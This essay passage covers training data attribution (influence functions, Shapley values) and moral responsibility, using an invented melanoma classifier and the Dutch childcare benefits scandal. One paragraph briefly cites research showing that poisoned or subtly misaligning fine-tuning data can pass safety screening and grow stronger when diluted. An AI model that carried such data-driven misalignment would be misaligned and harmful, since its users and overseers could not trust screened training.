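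Koh and Liang adapted an older statistical tool, the influence function, to estimate the result without retraining. Training ideally ends at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error. The images still pull the weights in different directions, but the pulls balance. Without one image, the balance shifts and the weights move a little. The method estimates how far they would move, and then how much that would change the error on the patient's photograph:

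change in L(z_test) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- z is the training image that we imagine removing, with its label, and z_test is the patient's photograph with the correct label.
- n is the number of training images.
- θ̂ stands for the weights after training.
- L is the loss, or penalty for a wrong answer.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes.
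- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a movement of the weights.
- ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

The result is positive if the loss would rise without the image, which means the image was helping, and negative if the image was making the mistake worse.

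The formula assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actually removing images and retraining. In large neural networks, the loss usually isn't bowl-shaped and training usually doesn't reach its lowest point. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

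Koh and Liang also found that a training example can make a model's predictions worse even when nothing is wrong with the example. They trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s, and many of the images that made it worse at recognising a particular 7 were correctly labelled 7s that looked different from it. An image could therefore rank among the top causes of an error even though its labeller made no mistake.

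### Two images and one missed melanoma

Suppose two training images, A and B, both show melanomas that somebody labelled "benign". Let v be 1 if the classifier misses the patient's melanoma and 0 if it catches it. The removal score of A is v(A, B) − v(B), the difference A makes when B is also in the training data.

The main alternative is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time, in every possible order. An example's Shapley value is the average change at the moment of adding it. In general,

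φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

where φᵢ is the value of example i, the sum covers every set S of the other examples, and "n−1 choose |S|" is the number of such sets of the same size as S. With two images, there are only two orders:

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

The scores depend on how the two images combine:

| | Either image is enough | It takes both images |
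|---|---|---|
| v with neither image | 0 | 0 |
| v with only A, or only B | 1 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Removal score of each image | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value of each image | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ |

If either image alone is enough to make the classifier miss the melanoma, removing just one changes nothing, so both images get a removal score of zero, even though the classifier would have detected the melanoma with both removed. If the error requires both images, removing either one prevents it, so each image's score equals the total effect. The Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use them to determine whether correcting one label would be enough.

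So an image can score 0, ½ or 1 depending on the measure and on what else is in the dataset. An engineer deciding what to delete has good reason to use removal, and a company dividing a payment among its data suppliers may prefer Shapley values, but neither method measures a share of blame. If a third image had the same wrong label, and any one of the three was enough, each Shapley value would fall to ⅓, even though the people who labelled A and B had done nothing differently. Responsibility needn't shrink in this way, as Kiener's example of the two assassins illustrates.

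Ghorbani and Zou derive the Shapley value from fairness conditions. For example, data that never changes the model's performance should get a value of zero, and two examples that always change it by the same amount should get the same value. These are sensible conditions for paying people, but none of them concerns what a contributor knew or intended.

Using records from 22 British health centres to predict colon cancer, they found that the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. They suggest this is because people who developed the disease tended to be older in the population as a whole, but in the Nottingham data the sick and the healthy were of similar ages. If so, the data could have a negative value without anyone in Nottingham having made a mistake.

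### How well does tracing work on large models?

The best result so far is in Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), which calculates the influence function exactly by working back through every step of training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, then repeatedly left out a random 1% of the fine-tuning data and retrained. Their predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual effect, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

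They succeed partly because they ask a more precise question. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Most methods can therefore estimate only the average result of training a new model. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the order and the starting weights fixed, so they can ask about one particular model. The melanoma patient is also asking about one particular model, but the company could answer this way only if it had recorded the order and the starting weights.

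Predicting the effect of dropping a random group is also different from finding the documents a model learned something from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to find these documents by fine-tuning a model with four billion weights on invented facts whose source documents they knew. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact came from one document, but found less than 10% of the right documents when each fact came from 50. For EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian differently, the figure fell from 70% to 45%. This is a serious weakness because real training data is full of repetition.

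This weakness may not be permanent. Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was usually in a few words of a document, and that standard methods lost it by averaging over the rest. Scoring only the most relevant words and changing the loss function improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search had already done well, but it helps only when the output and its source share distinctive words.

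In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained that pattern or fact. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% did for one pattern, as in "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". The scoring methods did better on reflexives in models trained on less text. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

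When the researchers traced facts such as Paris being the capital of France in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places. These wrong answers may still have helped the model learn the fact, but someone who wrote a sentence about Paris is not the author of the claim that it is France's capital. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken traces could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones.

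Other work gives further reasons for caution. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on three practical tasks and found that none was best at all three. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models matched the effects of actually deleting or reweighting data only weakly. Adding up the scores of individual examples can also miss their joint effects (*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, 2026), as the two mislabelled melanomas illustrate.

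Removing training examples and checking whether a model's behavior changes might miss a cause, even if the test is done perfectly. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why models picked up habits such as being confused about the date. For some small sets of prompts, they found that having a different model write the answers got rid of the habit, but dropping the prompts did not. Whether those examples caused the habit therefore depends on whether we compare the model with one trained without them or one trained on different answers to the same prompts.

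### What could the curator have known?

Tracing happens after the harm, but the knowledge condition concerns what someone could have foreseen. Two findings suggest that even a careful curator may fail to foresee some harms. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, harmful examples with little effect on their own can become effective when combined with clean data.

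A curator who screened the data properly may therefore have a good excuse, even if someone later traces an output to that data. The excuse will weaken as these findings become better known. A curator who now relies on screening alone should at least be able to explain why they thought it was enough.

The second finding also affects whom to ask. If a company supplies a dataset that is harmless by itself and a developer mixes it with other data, the supplier has no chance to test the mixture. A trace might still lead to the supplier's examples, although the developer chose the combination. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which uses attribution to study how narrow training on bad advice makes models misbehave more widely, argues that sorting examples into benign and malign is too simple. If so, it will sometimes be a mistake to ask who let the bad data in.

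### From character to cause

When researchers call a training image responsible for an output, they mean only that the image helped to cause the output, and few readers will think they are blaming the image. "Attributability" is easier to misunderstand. For Watson and Shoemaker, conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses their character. Papers on machine learning often use the word to mean that somebody can trace an outcome to whoever made or caused it.

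Cooper and colleagues make this change while explaining Watson. They summarise attributability as "a property assigned to an actor for bringing about a given outcome". On that definition, the child's death is attributable to Williams's careful lorry driver because he brought it about, but on Watson's it isn't, because the death shows nothing about what the driver values. The definitions can also differ the other way round. If a labeller marks melanomas "benign" out of spite and a colleague corrects every label in time, the labeller has brought about no missed cancers, but the mislabelling is still attributable to the labeller in Watson's sense because it expresses the labeller's spite.

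The change does little to weaken Cooper and colleagues' main argument, which is about accountability. But someone who read their paper and then Watson's could wrongly conclude that Watson thought causing harm was enough to reflect badly on a person.

Hutchinson and colleagues adopt Shoemaker's definition of attributability, but they also list it beside traceability as a goal of keeping records, and they ask only for "transparency about which actors bear" it. A signed design document can show who chose the images, but not whether the choice expressed that person's character. They also suggest looking at someone's history of trustworthy work, which is closer to what Shoemaker means because a history is at least evidence of character.

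People have to know whose act something was before they can judge anyone's character by it, but this doesn't support the newer usage, because training data attribution doesn't identify anyone's act. It links an output to an example, and only other records, such as a code for each labeller, can link the example to a person.

### Using a trace in an investigation

Suppose the investigator obtains the images and the training program, and finds that the images that most influenced the verdict come mainly from the 210 that the labellers disagreed about. With only 12,000 images, it should be practical to check this by retraining. The investigator could train several classifiers without the 210 images, and several more without 210 similar images that nobody disputed. If only the first group reliably detects the patient's melanoma, that is good evidence that the disputed images contributed to the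 mistake.

The trace helps most with answerability. The investigator can now ask the contractor's team leader about a specific instruction, which told labellers to choose "benign" when unsure, and can show that it affected this patient. But the trace can't show what the team leader's reasons were, or that they considered any. It would help more on Kiener's theory, because causing the harm is one of the two conditions for strict answerability. The investigator would still have to show that the team leader had an obligation to guard against missed cancers.

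Accountability in the moral sense depends on how the team leader regarded patients. Two team leaders could give the same instruction, one after being misled into thinking that a dermatologist would review every doubtful image before training started, and the other just to meet the deadline. The labels, the classifier and the attribution scores would be identical, but the patient's anger would be fitting only toward the second. Attributability also depends on the team leader's attitude, because only the second instruction might reveal callousness. Evidence of callousness would come from the diary or from the team leader's behaviour on other projects.

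For institutional accountability, a trace is one more piece of evidence that a forum can examine. A court or regulator could have its own expert repeat the retraining if the company had kept the data. It shouldn't penalise anyone based on an influence score alone, because the scores often pick out the wrong documents.

Tracing also starts from the data that a developer used, but the main problem with the skin-lesion collection was what it lacked. The product manager had asked for 500 melanomas on dark skin, and images that nobody collected can't appear in a ranking of the 12,000. An investigator could estimate the effect of adding such images, but would first have to suspect that they were missing and find some. The person who approved the sale despite the missing test contributed no images, so even a perfectly accurate trace would not lead to that person.

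## How do the three senses sort out responsibility in a real case?

The melanoma case is invented, so its file could contain whatever an investigator needed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as often happens in real cases, the files have gaps and people involved say they didn't know what was going on. It is also easy to blame the wrong thing, because the scandal involved a learning model, a harsh law and a political campaign against fraud.

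Dutch parents can get a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. An office of the tax authority pays it in advance and may ask for it back later. For years this office treated many parents who had made small mistakes as fraudsters and demanded back everything they had received. In *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), the tax authority's former director-general told a parliamentary inquiry that the debts sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and had pushed families into poverty.

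### What the model did

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a risk-classification model that the benefits office had used since 2013. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared new claims with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave each claim a risk score from 0 to 1. Each month, caseworkers checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand, but they couldn't see which indicators had raised a score. A family whose claim they checked might have to wait for its money and send in evidence.

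The score measured the risk that a claim was incorrect. It couldn't separate a fraudster from a parent who had misread the form.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the records, the model used it from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority says this began in 2013, but nobody documented the earlier training. The office had some reason to ask about nationality, because foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But no indicator measured lawful residence, so an applicant with a valid residence permit could get a higher score just for being foreign. The data protection authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

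According to the tax authority, staff dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. Dropping it may not have ended the unequal treatment, because the model still had many other indicators. Amnesty International's study of the case, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), explains that a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode can stand in for nationality.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

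Amnesty International's press release for the study, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presents tens of thousands of false fraud accusations as a result of the model's design. Its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), more cautiously calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The FAQ's description fits the evidence better.

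It helps here to separate the events, as Porter and colleagues recommend. They break the statement "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" into its parts. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, and an asterisk marks the decisions, actions and omissions of a machine. In this notation, there were at least two routes to harm:

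| | Claims the model selected | Investigations of childcare providers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Decision*: the model gives a claim a high score | Decision: staff follow up a tip about a provider, for example from the police |
| Next step | Action: a caseworker holds back the payment and asks for evidence | Action: staff stop the benefit for a whole group of parents, sometimes before looking at any of them individually |
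| Typical consequence | A late payment, and perhaps a correction | A demand to repay a whole year's benefit |

The second route didn't depend on the model. The tax authority told the data protection authority that it never used risk scores to choose which providers to investigate, though staff sometimes looked up the scores of parents in a case they had already opened. The second route also predates the model, which came into use in 2013. Uijlenbroek dates the parents' troubles to between 2010 and 2015.

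Small mistakes were so expensive mainly because of the law and the way officials applied it. The main source is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, had urged the cabinet to let the office make exceptions in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the office would have to work mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt that. Parliament considered adding such a clause but passed the law without one. Officials then took an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a parent who had failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit.

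Officials would still have stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents without the model. If their approach to repayment had been more proportionate, a high score from the model would mostly have led to delays and small corrections. A rough calculation also suggests that the model's reach was limited. At 100 claims a month, caseworkers checked about 3,100 claims during the 31 months for which the nationality indicator is on record. The true number may be higher, because the office also said that it checked, in principle, every claim that scored above 0.8.

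The discrimination still matters. A family that waited two months for its money because the applicant was foreign was wronged in a way that the size of the debt doesn't measure.

### How many families, and what have they received?

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to its answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each is entitled to at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total.

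The number of victims is in dispute. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The responsible state secretary, a junior minister, calls this incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that old records of letters sent can't show how a parent responded, and she refuses to put everyone through a new assessment. In the other direction, the quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised.

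Whichever number is right, it is not a count of the people the model harmed. The state secretary lists five signs that officials had been biased against an individual parent, such as stopping the benefit without looking at the case or demanding too many documents. None of these signs depends on whether the model had selected the claim.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a lost home or income. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation most of them choose was settling about 300 claims a month in September, but would need to settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target. By October it was expected to miss that target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*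 (2026).

### The actors and the three senses

The table shows what can be said about each group based on the official findings of 2020 and 2021. It has no row for the model because, as Porter and colleagues put it, an AI system can have tasks but not moral duties.

| | Attributability: a lasting attitude? | Answerability: a decision to justify? | Accountability: poor regard, and a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
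| Ministers and state secretaries | Unclear; several said they knew little | Yes: why they didn't act on warnings. They answered under oath | Some evidence of poor regard; the government fell in January 2021 |
| Parliament | Unclear; its members changed | Yes: why it passed the law without a hardship clause | The inquiry criticised it |
| Senior officials | Some evidence, mostly about the organisation | Yes: why they risked pursuing honest parents. They answered under oath | Strong evidence of poor regard; the fine fell on the organisation |
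| Model builders | Unclear | Yes: why they used nationality. Their director gave a reason | Discrimination, but no clear evidence of their attitudes |
| Caseworkers | Unclear | Yes for how they judged evidence, no for the model's selection | Unclear; the inquiry's remit excluded junior staff |
| Courts | Unclear | Yes: why they upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019 | The inquiry said they had failed to protect citizens |

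The first column would change under Porter and colleagues' definition, by which an outcome is morally attributable to someone who caused it voluntarily and could have foreseen it. The decision to use nationality would then be attributable to whoever made it, even if it revealed nothing lasting about that person. They have no separate category for answerability and treat asking for reasons as part of attributability. They also make attributability a condition of accountability, whereas Shoemaker thinks either can occur without the other. Porter and colleagues' framework leaves out public law, which is a serious gap in this case because the benefit rules and the main court rulings belong to it.

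### Evidence of attitude

The best evidence of a lasting attitude is the benefits office's savings target. From 2013 the office received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount by reducing wrongful benefit payments. Its management used this target to guide its decisions until 2019. Such a long commitment shows what an organisation values, if organisations can have anything like a character. It is weaker evidence about any one manager, who may have inherited the target and disliked it.

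One email is harder to interpret. In it, a member of staff proposed listing applications by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority says the writer meant nationality. Either way, the writer thought applicants' origins were worth examining for signs of fraud, and others can ask why. But the writer also mentioned applications that used the same login details as an earlier fraud, and one message isn't enough to call its author prejudiced.

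Staff had asked for monthly counts of applications by nationality, but the employee involved deleted the results, citing the new privacy rules. The data protection authority therefore couldn't establish what he had done with them.

### Who answered?

The same question has different answers for three politicians. Eric Wiebes became state secretary for finance in 2014 and learned at the end of that year that the all-or-nothing approach was being used in one group of cases. He had doubts but didn't push through a change. He had therefore seen a reason against the policy, as Shoemaker requires for answerability, and he can explain why it didn't persuade him to act.

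His predecessor, Frans Weekers, had launched the tougher campaign in 2013 and warned parliament that honest people might have to wait longer for their money. He testified that he didn't know officials were stopping benefits for whole groups, or how readily they accused parents of intent. By his account, he foresaw delays but not ruinous debts. He can still answer for the campaign and for not finding out how his officials carried it out.

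Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, heard in early 2013 that parents in one case faced high repayments but didn't ask for more information. That August his officials told him that full recovery was a very harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. His failure to ask may show that the parents' problem mattered little to him, but the evidence is mixed, since he later mentioned the high repayments when he proposed paying childcare providers directly.

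The tax authority (Belastingdienst) answered badly as an organisation. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and didn't use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years passed before the director of the benefits office said this had been incorrect or incomplete. In Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the data protection authority's chair complains that the tax authority misled investigators several times. When asked in 2019 for the legal basis for storing applicants' nationality, the tax authority cited a rule that allows necessary processing (Belastingdienst, 2019), but the investigators concluded that it hadn't shown why its uses of the data were necessary.

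An expression of regret can also fall short of an answer. Blankestijn (2020), who directed the benefits office from 2011 to 2018, begins *Schriftelijke verklaring van G.H. Blankestijn* by regretting that many parents got into difficulty because of the repayments. Anyone who had followed the news could have written that opening sentence. Parents needed him to explain the office's decisions, and the inquiry was able to question him about them under oath.

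### Who paid?

The officials who had explained themselves to the inquiry didn't have to pay the fine, because the data protection authority imposed it on the tax authority. The penalty decision came in November 2021, and Nextens gives the fine as €2.75 million. The state secretary at the time had already endorsed the findings, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

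Amnesty International notes that the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. That removed ministers whose departments had nothing to do with childcare benefit and who therefore had little to explain. Weekers had already resigned in 2014, after a debate about a different problem, a new bank account rule that delayed payments. He had no ministerial post to lose when he answered the inquiry's questions almost seven years later.

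Sanctions haven't reliably changed the state's conduct either. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times. In June 2026 the Council of State, which is also a court, concluded that penalty payments for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

Money doesn't settle every claim, either. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports the anger of families whose children the authorities had taken into care. The government had promised to reassess their files, but in September 2026 it was not going to for the time being. These families may receive compensation and still not know whether the decision to remove their children was right.

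### How officials judged the parents

Officials had judged parents' responsibility years before anyone questioned a minister under oath. They could label a parent's error "intent or gross negligence", a finding about quality of will. A parent with this label couldn't get a personal payment plan and had to repay the whole debt in 24 monthly instalments. If that failed, officials could seize the family's car or force the sale of its home.

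The inquiry found that officials had wrongly branded parents as deliberate fraudsters, at a time when almost any mistake could look like fraud. An honest mistake shows no ill will, so the condemnation was unwarranted. The sanction was also unfair by Watson's standard, because many parents had no reasonable opportunity to avoid it. Officials also held parents accountable without giving them a proper chance to answer. Another of the state secretary's five signs of bias is that officials noticed a gap in a parent's evidence and didn't ask for the missing item.

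### "Who did this?"

When parliament debated the inquiry's report, the MP Dijkhoff said he wanted to know who had done this and why, according to the Tweede Kamer record. The fall of the government was a kind of answer to the first question. But someone looking only for people to blame could easily overlook those who built the model. The inquiry's remit covered neither junior staff nor risk profiles that used nationality. The data protection authority interviewed staff, but mainly to decide whether the organisation had broken the law. The director said in explanation that foreign applicants' claims were more likely to be incorrect, but that doesn't explain why the builders left out residence status, which the law required the office to consider. Another team building a similar model would benefit from knowing why, even if none of the original builders deserves resentment.

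The courts are easy to misjudge for the same reason. The inquiry concluded that the law had not required the all-or-nothing approach. A judge who sincerely thought it did may have shown no contempt for anyone, but still owes parents a better explanation than "that was the law". On Kiener's theory of strict answerability, even a careful caseworker might be answerable to an honest family whose payment she held up.

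The analysis does not judge whether the model's builders cared about the people it would single out, or what most caseworkers were like, because there is too little evidence. It also has no category for one of the inquiry's most important findings, that for too long nobody at the top had seen how serious the problems were and taken responsibility for the whole. That is a failure of responsibility as a role, which Porter and colleagues' framework does include. The social affairs ministry set the conditions for the benefit and the finance ministry collected the debts, so each could give an honest account of its own part while the parents dealt with both.
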